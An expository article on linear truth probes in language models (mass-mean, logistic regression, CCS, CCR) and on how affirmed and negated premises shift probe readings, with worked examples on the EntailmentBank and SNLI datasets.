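# Choosing premises when measuring how language models represent truth

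## Truth probes and the ways premises differ

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate how true the model represents a sentence to be, as a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers want this estimate because a model can give a wrong answer while its internal state still carries the right one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put a series of wrongly answered questions before each question they asked. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. A probe on the same model's activations scored 82.1 per cent without the misleading prefix and 83.8 per cent with it.

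In that experiment a good reading ignores the context, but often the context should affect the reading. For example, if a text first establishes that December is a winter month in New York, a reader has more reason to believe that New York's days are shortest in December. To study this, researchers place one sentence, the premise (Q), before the sentence that the probe reads, the hypothesis (H), and measure how much the reading changes. The meaning of that change depends on the premise they chose, and two premises that look similar can differ in more than one respect.

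### From a sentence to a probability

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation.

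Information moves only forwards through the text, so a premise can affect the activations of a hypothesis that follows it, but not the reverse. The model also keeps no memory between runs, so an experimenter can present the same hypothesis with and without a premise and compare the two readings without one run affecting the other.

A linear truth probe takes one activation, x, and a fixed vector of the same length, θ, the truth direction. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the dot product x·θ, which measures how far x lies along θ. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then squeezes that number into a probability:

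p(x) = σ(x·θ)

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a dot product of 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. Researchers usually subtract the dataset's average activation first, so that 0 falls in the middle of the data. A longer θ makes the probabilities more extreme without changing which side of 0.5 a sentence falls on, so a shift of 0.2 on one probe need not equal a shift of 0.2 on another. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, the central study of premise effects, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) therefore rescale their probes so that the readings of hypotheses without premises have the same variance under every method.

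The experimenter still has to pick a token and a layer to probe. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on two prompts that differed in one word. The first ended with a true statement about Toronto and the second with a false one about Chicago. They copied activations from the first run into the second, one position at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference shifted from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Activations over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation strongly affected this preference, and they read their probes at the punctuation. Schouten and colleagues ended each sentence with "is correct" or "is incorrect" and read their probes at that last word.

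*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four types of probe and finds that their accuracy peaks in the middle layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) warns that early layers seem to capture surface features of the text, which can predict truth on one dataset but not on another.

### Fitting the truth direction

Schouten and colleagues present every statement in two versions, one calling it correct and one calling it incorrect, so exactly one version is true. The activations for these versions are x⁺ and x⁻. The final reading is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), or p = ½(p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)). If the probe gives 0.8 to the "correct" version and 0.3 to the "incorrect" one, the reading is 0.75. They find θ in four ways.

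Mass-mean probing, which Marks and Tegmark introduced, needs labels but no optimisation. The direction runs from the average false sentence to the average true one:

θ = mean(x of true sentences) − mean(x of false sentences)

Logistic regression also needs labels. Schouten and colleagues fit it on the difference within each pair, which cancels whatever the two versions share, such as their topic. With dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻, and yᵢ = 1 if the "correct" version is the true one and 0 otherwise, the fit looks for the θ that minimises

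−Σ ( yᵢ log σ(θ·dᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ·dᵢ)) )

apart from a standard penalty on large weights. (They print the subtraction the other way round. In the order given here θ points towards truth.)

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns and colleagues, uses no labels at all. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation should have probabilities that sum to one, and it minimises the average over all pairs of

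(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

A probe that returns 0.5 for everything makes the first term zero, so the second term penalises uncertainty. That term is 0.25 for a pair at 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.01 for a pair at 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues also subtract the mean of all the x⁺ and the mean of all the x⁻ separately, because otherwise the probe could just detect which word ends the sentence. The loss doesn't determine which end of θ corresponds to true, so Burns and colleagues score both assignments and keep the better one.

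The accuracy of CCS can vary widely with its random starting point. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, fitted it from 30 starting points on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. On statements about cities, it reached 99 per cent every time. On the two datasets that the premise experiments use, it averaged 79 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 (EntailmentBank, school science) and 71 per cent with a standard deviation of 14 (SNLI, descriptions of pictures). They also found that the second term does more than prevent hedging. Without it, accuracy on the cities fell to 70 per cent, and blocking the all-0.5 solution by other means did not restore it. Their explanation is that the term pulls θ towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in paired data truth is often one of those.

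Contrast-consistent reflection (CCR) is the variant that Schouten and colleagues propose for more stable fitting. It minimises the average of

‖x⁺ − Px⁻‖, with P = I − 2wwᵀ

where w is a vector of length one and P reflects a point in the plane at right angles to w. CCS asks only that the two versions lie equally far from the plane on opposite sides; CCR asks that they be mirror images. After 1,000 training steps, CCR probes from different starting points had reached identical accuracy and CCS probes had not. The matrix P is the same for w and −w, so here too something outside the loss has to settle which end is true.

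The choice of method affects more than accuracy. If another feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts θ away from that feature to separate the classes better, so θ is no longer the direction along which the model encodes truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding θ to the activations of false statements and checking whether the model then labelled them true. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions fitted on statements about cities, the mass-mean direction closed 77 per cent of the gap between false and true statements and the logistic-regression direction closed 13 per cent, although the two kinds of probe had classified the statements about equally well.

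All of this assumes that one direction works for many kinds of sentence, and recent evidence casts doubt on this. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds that the directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall and break down when a model must compute intermediate results to judge a statement. Judging a hypothesis whose truth depends on a premise may be more like computing intermediate results than recalling a fact.

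### What can differ between premises

One item in Schouten and colleagues' data comes from a school science question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight. Simplified a little, it gives this pair:

- Premise: "December is during the winter for New York."
- Hypothesis: "In New York, days are shortest in December."

The experimenter writes the premise into a frame, such as 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct.' The baseline, p(h), is the probe's reading of the hypothesis with no premise before it. The premise effect is the change from that baseline after an affirmed premise.

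Polarity is whether the frame affirms the premise ("is correct") or negates it ("is incorrect"). The premise content is the part inside the quotation marks, and its truth does not depend on the frame. The relation between that content and the hypothesis is entailment if the content guarantees the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutrality if it does neither. Relevance is whether learning the content should change one's confidence in the hypothesis.

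Datasets apply the word "entailment" loosely. January is in winter too, so the New York premise does not strictly guarantee its hypothesis, and a reader has to supply some astronomy. The original item comes with a second premise, that New York lies in the northern hemisphere, and still leaves part of the inference to the reader. With entailment in this everyday sense, each property can change while the other three stay put:

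| Premise | Days are shortest in | Polarity | Content | Relation | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "December is during the winter for New York" is correct | December | affirmed | true | entails | yes |
| "December is during the winter for New York" is incorrect | December | negated | true | entails | yes |
| "New York has daylight in every month except December" is correct | December | affirmed | false | entails | yes |
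| "December is during the winter for New York" is correct | June | affirmed | true | contradicts | yes |
| "December is colder than October in New York" is correct | December | affirmed | true | neutral | yes |
| "Bark covers the trunk of a tree" is correct | December | affirmed | true | neutral | no |

The second row differs from the first only in polarity. It is the easiest row to misread because its content is still true but the line as a whole is now false. A line is true when its content is either true and affirmed or false and negated.

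The third row changes the truth of the content, which requires changing its wording. A dark December would make December's days the shortest, but that does not happen in New York. Polarity is the only one of the four properties that an experimenter can flip without changing the wording of either the content or the hypothesis.

The fourth row has the same premise as the first but a different hypothesis, which shows that the relation belongs to the pair and not to the premise alone. Schouten and colleagues make their EntailmentBank contradictions this way, by combining the premises with a wrong answer to the question. A true premise cannot contradict a true hypothesis, so switching from entailment to contradiction while keeping the premise true also makes the hypothesis false. A high reading after an entailing premise might then reflect the premise, or only that the model already represented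 the hypothesis as true. Subtracting the baseline is one way to rule out the second possibility.

The premises in the last two rows are both neutral. Cold weather is some evidence of winter, and so of short days, but it doesn't settle whether the days are short. The premise about bark has nothing to do with day length. Irrelevant premises are therefore only one kind of neutral premise.

### Prior, conditional and marginal belief

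Suppose the probe works and the reading after a premise is 0.76. There are three different things it might be a reading of. Prior belief is belief in the hypothesis without the context, P(H). Conditional belief takes the context at its word: P(H | Q) after an affirmed premise and P(H | not-Q) after a negated one. Marginal belief ignores what the context asserts about the premise and weighs the hypothesis by the model's own view of it:

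P(H | Q)·P(Q) + P(H | not-Q)·P(not-Q)

Suppose the model's belief in the hypothesis alone is 0.6, rising to 0.9 if December is in winter and falling to 0.2 if it is not, and its belief that December is in winter is 0.8. After "is correct", prior belief is 0.6, conditional belief is 0.9 and marginal belief is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. After "is incorrect", conditional belief drops to 0.2, while prior and marginal belief stay the same.

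The prior and the marginal differ when the premise raises a consideration that played no part in reading the hypothesis alone. By the law of total probability, they would be equal for a perfectly coherent reasoner who had already taken the season into account.

A probe's construction does not determine which of the three beliefs it tracks. The probe receives only the hypothesis's activations, not the text. Attention may or may not carry the premise into those activations, and Schouten and colleagues allow that a model might represent both P(H) and P(H | Q) in different layers. Fitting the probe does little to resolve this. Hypotheses that stand alone have no context to accept or reject, so the three beliefs coincide, and a direction that separates true from false on them could follow any of the three once a premise is added.

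### Coherence as a standard

Accuracy on labelled sentences cannot show that a probe has found belief, since many other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein recall testing earlier probes, which other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a dataset of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some further training on negations. What the probes had found did not behave as belief in a sentence and its negation should.

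They therefore list coherence as one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects, and use (the model must draw on the representation in producing its output). Coherence means that the readings approximately obey the laws of probability, that they extend to logical combinations of sentences, and that a paraphrase gets the same reading as the original. One argument for coherence comes from decision theory, where rational degrees of belief are probabilities. Another is that any measuring instrument should give the same reading for the same attitude, however it is worded. If "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" got very different readings, there would be no good answer to what the model believes.

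Coherence can also be tested without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still sum to one. However, properties other than truth can pass the test too. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that "most Westerners believe this sentence" can satisfy the same constraints as "this sentence is true", and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe. Coherence is therefore only modest evidence in favour of a probe, although incoherence is strong evidence against it.

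Herrmann and Levinstein apply the requirement to beliefs at a single moment. They deliberately leave open how beliefs should change as a model reads new information in its prompt, though they name the standard Bayesian answer, conditionalisation, under which the new belief in any H after learning E should equal the old P(H | E). Premise experiments study such changes, and how their results are judged depends on whether the experimenter expects to find marginal or conditional belief. A reading of 0.76 after both "is correct" and "is incorrect" would be coherent as marginal belief but a failure as conditional belief.

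## The effect of an affirmed premise

Schouten and colleagues define the premise effect (PE) as the reading of a hypothesis after an affirmed premise minus the reading of the same hypothesis without it:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Here h is the hypothesis's activation, and q⁺ means that an affirmed premise came before the hypothesis. If the probe gives 0.55 for "In New York, days are shortest in December" alone and 0.80 after the premise about winter, the premise effect is 0.25.

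Premise sensitivity is the mean absolute premise effect over a dataset of N pairs:

(1/N) Σ |PEᵢ|

Premise sensitivity averages the absolute values of the changes because the datasets mix entailing and contradicting premises. If one premise raises a reading by 0.3 and another lowers a reading by 0.3, the plain average is zero even though both premises had an effect, while the sensitivity is 0.3. But the absolute value also counts changes in the wrong direction and random fluctuation, which can't cancel out once every change is positive. Premise sensitivity therefore measures how much the readings change, not whether they change correctly. To measure that, Schouten and colleagues use a separate score, which counts only falls after entailing premises and rises after contradicting ones.

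The baseline limits how large the effect can be. Since a reading lies between 0 and 1, PE can't be more than 1 − p(h) or less than −p(h). A hypothesis with a reading of 0.95 without the premise can gain at most 0.05. A small effect can therefore mean that the premise made no difference to the model's judgment, or that the model already represented the hypothesis as true.

### One measurement, step by step

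For the New York item, the experimenter writes four prompts, each opening with the question and two possible answers, December and June. Two prompts then affirm the premises, and the other two omit them. In each pair, one prompt ends by calling the answer "December" correct and the other ends by calling it incorrect.

For each prompt, the experimenter subtracts the average activation from the activation at the last word and takes the dot product with θ. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

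| | Dot product, "correct" version | Dot product, "incorrect" version | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No premise | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.55 |
| Affirmed premises | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.80 |

The logistic function turns 1.6 into 0.83 and −1.2 into 0.23. The reading is 0.80, the average of 0.83 and 1 − 0.23. The same calculation without premises gives 0.55, so the premise effect is 0.25.

Averaging the two versions removes some changes unrelated to the hypothesis. Suppose any extra text raises the probability of both versions by 0.1. The "correct" version then adds 0.1 to the sum and the "incorrect" version subtracts 0.1, so the reading stays the same. A premise can have an effect only if it changes the difference between the two probabilities.

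If θ were twice as long, the same activations would give readings of 0.60 and 0.94 and an effect of 0.34. Schouten and colleagues therefore calibrate their probes on the baseline readings, so an effect is large if the premise changes a reading a lot compared with how much the baseline readings vary between hypotheses.

### The datasets and models

EntailmentBank contains science facts arranged as premises and conclusions. It is based on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams, and Schouten and colleagues join the premises back to those questions. Most items have two or three premises, and the affirmed condition labels them all correct, so the "premise" in the premise effect is often several sentences. The question stays in the prompt when the premises are removed, so even the baseline has some context.

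SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) contains pairs of sentences about pictures. The prompt tells the model that it is looking at picture A, which is next to an unrelated picture B. The premise describes A, and the hypothesis makes a further claim about A. In one entailing pair, the premise is that an elderly person is kissing a dog on the cheek, and the hypothesis is that the person is showing the dog affection. In one contradicting pair, the premise is that two athletes are wrestling in a gymnasium, and the hypothesis is that they are playing badminton.

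The two datasets differ in what the model could have learned in training. It may have learned why fog reduces visibility, and could evaluate that hypothesis without a premise. It has had no access to picture A, so the premise is its only real evidence about what the picture shows. However, a known flaw of SNLI is that a classifier can often predict from the hypothesis alone whether it is entailed or contradicted, because of regularities in how people wrote the sentences.

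Schouten and colleagues run these prompts through Meta's Llama 2 (2023), with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo (2024), with 7 billion parameters. They use OLMo both with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). These models are small and old by current standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer ones.

### What affirmed premises do to the readings

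This table gives the average readings after affirmed premises for Llama 2 7B. Each row uses the probe from its most accurate layer. "Own output" is the probability the model gives to "correct" as the next word, rescaled so that the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" sum to one.

| Method | Premises in training | EntailmentBank, entailed | EntailmentBank, contradicted | SNLI, entailed | SNLI, contradicted |
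|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | – | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | none | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Mass-mean | none | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| CCR | none | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | affirmed | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Mass-mean | affirmed | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| CCR | affirmed | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

In every row, entailed hypotheses score higher than contradicted ones. On EntailmentBank, the gap for logistic regression is 0.54 when it is trained without premises and 0.82 when it is trained with them. The gap for the model's own output is 0.23. The output's gap could be smaller partly because of scale, since the calibration applies to the probes. But accuracy doesn't depend on scale in this way, and it follows the same order, at 80 per cent for the output, 93 for logistic regression trained without premises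 and 96 with them.

Subtracting the average baseline of about 0.50 from the values in this table can misstate the premise effect, because that baseline averages over entailed and contradicted hypotheses together. In EntailmentBank, the entailed hypotheses are right answers and the contradicted ones are wrong answers, so a working probe should score the first group above 0.50 and the second below it even without premises. For entailed hypotheses in the second row, the subtraction gives 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28, but if those hypotheses averaged 0.60 without premises, the premises would have added only 0.18. Premise sensitivity avoids this problem by subtracting each hypothesis's own baseline before averaging.

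The larger Llama 2 model doesn't respond more strongly to an affirmed premise. On EntailmentBank, logistic regression trained without premises gives 0.70 and 0.31 on the 13B model, a smaller gap than on the 7B model. Trained with affirmed premises, it gives 0.90 and 0.12. The two models differ most in CCR trained without premises, which reaches 63 per cent accuracy on the 7B model and 94 per cent on the 13B model. CCR uses no labels during fitting, so its weak result on the 7B model may mean that it found a direction other than truth.

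### Training with and without premises

Schouten and colleagues fit each kind of probe twice, once on hypotheses alone (no-premise training) and once on hypotheses that follow affirmed premises (affirmed-premise training). With no-premise training, any difference between the "correct" and "incorrect" versions must come from what the model learned before the experiment. With affirmed-premise training, it can also come from how the hypothesis relates to the premises.

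In SNLI, a hypothesis counts as true when it follows from the description of the picture, so a supervised probe trained with affirmed premises learns to detect whether it does. This makes a large premise effect less surprising after such training. The probe's readings of 0.93 and 0.06 show that the information is present in the activations, but the probe was trained to respond to premises. If a probe is trained without premises, its response to one must come from how the premise changes the activations along a direction that was fitted without it.

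If the model kept its prior belief in a separate direction, and a probe trained without premises found that direction, the probe would stay accurate and its readings would hardly change when premises were added. Schouten and colleagues looked for this pattern in each layer of Llama 2 7B on EntailmentBank. All methods were somewhat sensitive to premises. Sensitivity was lower after training without premises, but in no layer did a probe seem to be both more accurate than chance and insensitive to premises.

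This counts against a separate store of prior belief but doesn't rule one out. Training without premises doesn't separate prior from conditional belief, so a probe could learn a mixture of the two. Sensitivity to premises can also come from random changes that any extra text causes. The same probes give the same hypotheses different average readings when the premises are negated, which is better evidence that the premises' content matters.

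No-premise training on SNLI is also a problem because the labels depend on whether a description that the model doesn't see entails or contradicts each hypothesis. A supervised probe can therefore learn the labels only from regularities in the hypotheses. Logistic regression still reaches readings of 0.67 and 0.32 once the premises are added, and Schouten and colleagues take this response to premises as a sign that it found more than those regularities. EntailmentBank is a cleaner test of no-premise training because its correct answers don't depend on the premises.

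Newer studies have put more effort into finding a direction whose readings don't depend on context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google, yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They fitted a logistic regression to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. When they fitted it with no prior conversation, a prompt declaring "opposite day", followed by a few reversed answers, flipped the readings.

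They then included opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that the probe had to give the right reading whether or not the model was supposed to reverse its answers. They tested this more robust direction on two replayed conversations, one in which an AI system discusses its own consciousness and one in which it makes claims about chakras and describes itself as a god. Readings for questions related to the conversation still flipped, while readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The changes began at the point where factuality could first be read reliably from the activations, about a third of the way through the layers.

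This fits the Llama 2 result in a much larger model. Where the reading is accurate, it is also sensitive to relevant context. However, these conversations prompt the model to play a role, which a single premise doesn't. Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker changes when the context was a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction. Their result therefore shows that training on one kind of context doesn't guarantee that a direction will be stable in another, but it is weaker evidence of how a model treats an ordinary assertion.

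A related question is whether truth with a premise and truth without one lie along the same direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* compares them in four newer models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters. For each statement, it subtracts the activation for a false completion from the activation for a true one, first without context and then with it, and measures the angle between the two differences:

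angle = arccos( v_c · v_nc / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_nc‖) )

Here v_c is the difference with context and v_nc is the difference without it. The angle between them is close to 90 degrees in early layers and falls sharply towards the middle ones, though it never reaches zero in any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, it reaches its minimum near layer 15. In later layers it stays level or grows again, depending on the dataset.

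If the directions differ, this would help explain why affirmed-premise training gives more extreme readings, because it fits θ to the direction that matters when premises are present. The partial overlap would explain why no-premise probes also respond. But the minimum angle is weaker evidence than it looks. The study averages angles between differences for single statements, and those differences contain noise. Since an angle can't be negative, noise makes the average positive even if the underlying truth direction is the same. A better test would compare directions fitted to many statements and repeat the fits to show how much the directions vary by chance.

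### Dividing by the premise effect

Schouten and colleagues also use the premise effect to scale their four consistency scores, two for irrelevant premises and two for negated ones. Each score divides a change in the reading by the premise effect of the same pair. If an irrelevant premise changes a reading by 0.05 and the original premise changes it by 0.25, the score is 0.2. This scaling lets them compare methods whose readings respond more or less strongly overall.

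Dividing by each pair's own premise effect lets pairs with effects close to zero dominate the average. For example, suppose the readings of three hypotheses each change by 0.05 after an irrelevant premise, and their premise effects are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.01. Their scores are 0.17, 0.17 and 5, which average 1.78. The third pair accounts for almost all of that average, though its irrelevant premise changed the reading no more than the others did. More data may not help, because the average of such ratios doesn't converge to a finite value if effects arbitrarily close to zero are common enough.

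Schouten and colleagues therefore report trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme scores. This stabilises the result, but the largest scores tend to come from pairs with the smallest premise effects. Trimming is likely to remove many of these pairs, including those whose hypothesis already had a reading near 0 or 1.

The division also affects comparisons between the two kinds of training. Suppose an irrelevant premise changes the probe's reading by 0.10 after either kind of training, while the original premise changes it by 0.20 after no-premise training and 0.40 after affirmed-premise training. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although the probe responds to irrelevant text as much as before. It helps to look at the undivided changes as well.

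Averaging the changes first and then dividing by the premise sensitivity would be steadier, though Schouten and colleagues don't do this. In the example with three hypotheses, this gives 0.05 / 0.203, or about 0.25. The result still expresses the error in units of the premise effect, but one pair can no longer dominate it.

### Reasons for and against affirmed premises

Schouten and colleagues don't argue for using affirmed premises as the reference case, so the reasons here are a reconstruction. The main one is that probability theory makes a definite prediction for conditional belief. If Q entails H, then "Q and H" is true in exactly the same cases as Q, and

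P(H | Q) = P(Q and H) / P(Q) = 1

provided that P(Q) is above zero. If Q contradicts H, the same calculation gives 0. The everyday entailments in these datasets are weaker, so belief may not go all the way to 1 or 0, but it should still move in that direction. An experimenter can therefore tell a right change from a wrong one without knowing how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. Denying an entailing premise gives no such fixed value, because H may still be true for another reason.

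Affirmed premises are also more like ordinary text. Writers usually state what they want the reader to accept, and less often quote a sentence to call it incorrect. The same is true of documents that people give a model to consult. The frame "The statement ... is correct" is somewhat artificial, but it is easier for the model to process than a frame that requires it to reverse the content.

However, an affirmed premise can't reliably distinguish conditional from marginal belief. In the earlier example of the three beliefs, the premise effect would be positive in both cases, at 0.30 for conditional belief and 0.16 for marginal belief. An experimenter who observed 0.16 couldn't tell whether the model doubted the premise or accepted it but treated it as only modestly connected to the hypothesis.

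True premises might also have an effect simply because they are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a toy model that is more confident in facts it learned in training when the context is true. In that model, an intermediate vector is shorter after true text than after false text. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector according to its length, which makes the model more confident after true text.

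If something similar happens in larger models, it could look like a premise effect on EntailmentBank. The premises there are true, and a model that became more confident in what it already knew would favor right answers more strongly over wrong ones, even if it didn't connect the premise to the hypothesis. This explanation is less likely to apply to SNLI, because the model has no existing knowledge of the picture.

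In either dataset, the effect might also reflect something other than belief. An entailing premise makes "is correct" a more likely continuation of the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites Schouten and colleagues for the warning that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The probe might also follow the answer the model would give. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe on the first turn of a conversation and applies it unchanged after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moves with the answer the model keeps.

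A simpler alternative explanation is word matching. One EntailmentBank item is about the main function of a tree's trunk, and the possible answers are "air" and "support". Both premises contain a form of the word "support" and neither mentions air. A probe that responded to the presence of the answer's words in the premises would give a higher reading to the right answer, even if the model inferred nothing from them. Word matching is less able to explain results on SNLI, where contradictions often reuse the premise's words. For example, one premise describes a girl with flowers in her hand, and the hypothesis is that she isn't holding flowers. On EntailmentBank, the premise effect alone doesn't distinguish matching from inference, but negating the premises changes what they claim while keeping the matching words.

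## The effect of a negated premise

To negate a premise, the experimenter changes "is correct" to "is incorrect" and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. In the New York item, the model now reads 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is incorrect' before the same hypothesis about December. The negated-premise effect is the change from the baseline:

negated-premise effect = p(h; q⁻) − p(h)

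Here q⁻ means that a negated premise came before the hypothesis. An affirmed premise that entails the hypothesis should raise the reading. If that premise is negated, there are two opposing expectations for the reading.

A reader who trusts the text accepts that December isn't in New York's winter. That removes a reason to think December's days are the shortest, so the reading should fall below the baseline or at least return to it. Schouten and colleagues measure failures to do this with a score called E3:

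E3 = max( (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0 )

A reader who relies on their own view of the premise knows that December is a winter month, whatever the text claims. This reader ignores the word "incorrect" and ends up with the same belief as after "is correct". E4 measures any difference between the two:

E4 = | (p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)) / PE |

PE is the premise effect of the same pair, so a score of 1 means the error is as large as that effect. PE should be negative for a contradicting premise. Dividing by a negative PE reverses the direction of the test, so the same formulas work for both relations.

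Which expectation is right depends on the purpose. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that following false context is acceptable when the aim is to stay grounded in a given text, but not when the aim is factual correctness. Someone who wants a summary of a document needs the model to follow the text, while someone checking the document's facts needs it to judge whether the text is true. If the premise effect isn't zero, no probe can score zero on both E3 and E4.

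E3 takes its direction from the premise effect, not from the label. Suppose an entailing premise wrongly lowers a reading from 0.50 to 0.40, and negating it raises the reading to 0.55. E3 is then zero because the two changes go in opposite directions, even though both are wrong. So E3 measures whether a probe is consistent with itself, and the separate score for wrong-way premise effects is needed to detect such mistakes.

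### Three orderings of the readings

In an appendix, Schouten and colleagues go through three ways the baseline and the two readings can be ordered when an entailing premise raises the reading. With invented numbers, the scores are:

| Reading after the negated premise | p(h) | p(h; q⁺) | p(h; q⁻) | E3 | E4 | E3 + E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the other two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
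| Above both | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Below both | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

In the top row, the premise effect is 0.30, of which 0.10 remains when the premise is negated. E3 is therefore 0.10 / 0.30 and E4 is 0.20 / 0.30. Moving the negated reading between 0.50 and 0.80 raises one error and lowers the other, but their sum is always 1.

The middle row is what the appendix calls "double wrong". Negating a supporting premise raised the reading by more than affirming it did, which makes no sense either for a reader who trusts the text or for one who relies on their own view. Both scores penalise the extra 0.10.

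In the bottom row, the negated premise lowers the reading below the baseline. This drop is acceptable for a reader who trusts the text, so E3 is zero. E4 is 0.45 / 0.30, or 1.50.

Both scores depend on a single number, though the appendix doesn't put it this way. Let r be the negated-premise effect divided by the premise effect. Then

E3 = max(r, 0) and E4 = |1 − r|

An r of 1 means that negation made no difference, an r of 0 means that the reading returned to the baseline, and a negative r means that it moved the other way. In the table, r is 0.33, 1.50 and −0.50.

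Schouten and colleagues treat 1 as the best sum one can expect and use the sum to mark the best scores in their results. This penalizes a probe that follows the text closely. The bottom row's sum of 1.50 is worse than the top row's, although the reader in the bottom row did exactly what E3 requires and the reader in the top row did so only partly. Looking at the two scores separately is safer.

### What follows from denying a premise

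Much less follows logically from a negated premise than from an affirmed one. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a set of sentence pairs for testing how models handle negation, defines entailment, contradiction and neutrality by what happens if the premise is true, so its definitions don't cover a false premise.

In one SNLI example, the premise describes four children playing in water, and the hypothesis is that they are wet. If the premise is false, the children might be dry, or they might be wet from standing in the rain. Concluding that they are dry would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The same applies when the premise contradicts the hypothesis. If two athletes aren't wrestling, they may or may not be playing badminton.

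Schouten and colleagues therefore allow two outcomes. The relation can switch, so that a supporting premise becomes evidence against the hypothesis, or become neutral. Switching is more likely in EntailmentBank because each question offers only two answers. For example, if a trunk's purpose isn't to support the tree, the only other choice is "air".

SNLI descriptions more often become neutral when negated, partly because they are long. In the premise about the elderly person, the person is holding and kissing a white dog. The description is incorrect if any of these details is false. If the dog were brown, for example, the description would be incorrect, but the person would still be showing the dog affection.

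Probability theory is more definite than logic about the direction. A coherent reader's belief in H before reading anything is a weighted average of two beliefs:

P(H) = P(Q)·P(H | Q) + P(not-Q)·P(H | not-Q)

If one of two numbers is above their weighted average, the other must be below it. So if learning Q would raise a reader's belief in H, learning not-Q must lower it, unless the reader was already certain about Q. Rearranging the equation also gives the size of the change:

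P(H | not-Q) − P(H) = −( P(Q) / P(not-Q) ) · ( P(H | Q) − P(H) )

The ratio r is therefore minus the odds of Q. In the earlier example, the reader is 80 per cent sure that December is in winter, and believes the hypothesis at 0.9 if it is and at 0.2 if it isn't. A coherent prior for the hypothesis is then 0.76. Affirming the premise raises this by 0.14 and denying it lowers it by 0.56, four times as much. When a reader already believes a premise, accepting its denial changes their belief in the hypothesis much more than hearing it affirmed does.

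A description of an unknown picture has tiny odds of being right. A reader who gives one a 1 per cent chance should barely lower that estimate when someone calls it incorrect. The coherent answer on SNLI is therefore very close to the baseline, while on science facts that the model already accepts, it could be far below the baseline.

EntailmentBank complicates this because its prompts negate every premise at once. In the New York item, the negated prompt denies both the premise about winter and the one about the northern hemisphere. The equation above covers every case where the premises are not both true, including those where only one is false, which the experiment never tests. Denying both premises can also imply more than denying just one. Here, the two denials together describe a city in the southern hemisphere, where the days would be shortest in June.

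### When E4 measures something separate

E4 is based on Schouten and colleagues' expectation that marginal belief will be about the same after either kind of premise. Marginal belief here is the average of P(H | Q = τ) over the premise's two truth values τ, true and false, weighted by the model's own probability for each value. If the model stays 80 per cent sure of the premise in both cases, both averages in the New York example are 0.76.

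But by the law of total probability, this average equals P(H) for a coherent reader who had already taken the season into account. That reader would give the hypothesis a probability of 0.76 before reading the premise, after reading it affirmed and after reading it denied. The premise effect would be zero and E4 would be zero divided by zero, so E4 couldn't test for marginal belief separately from prior belief.

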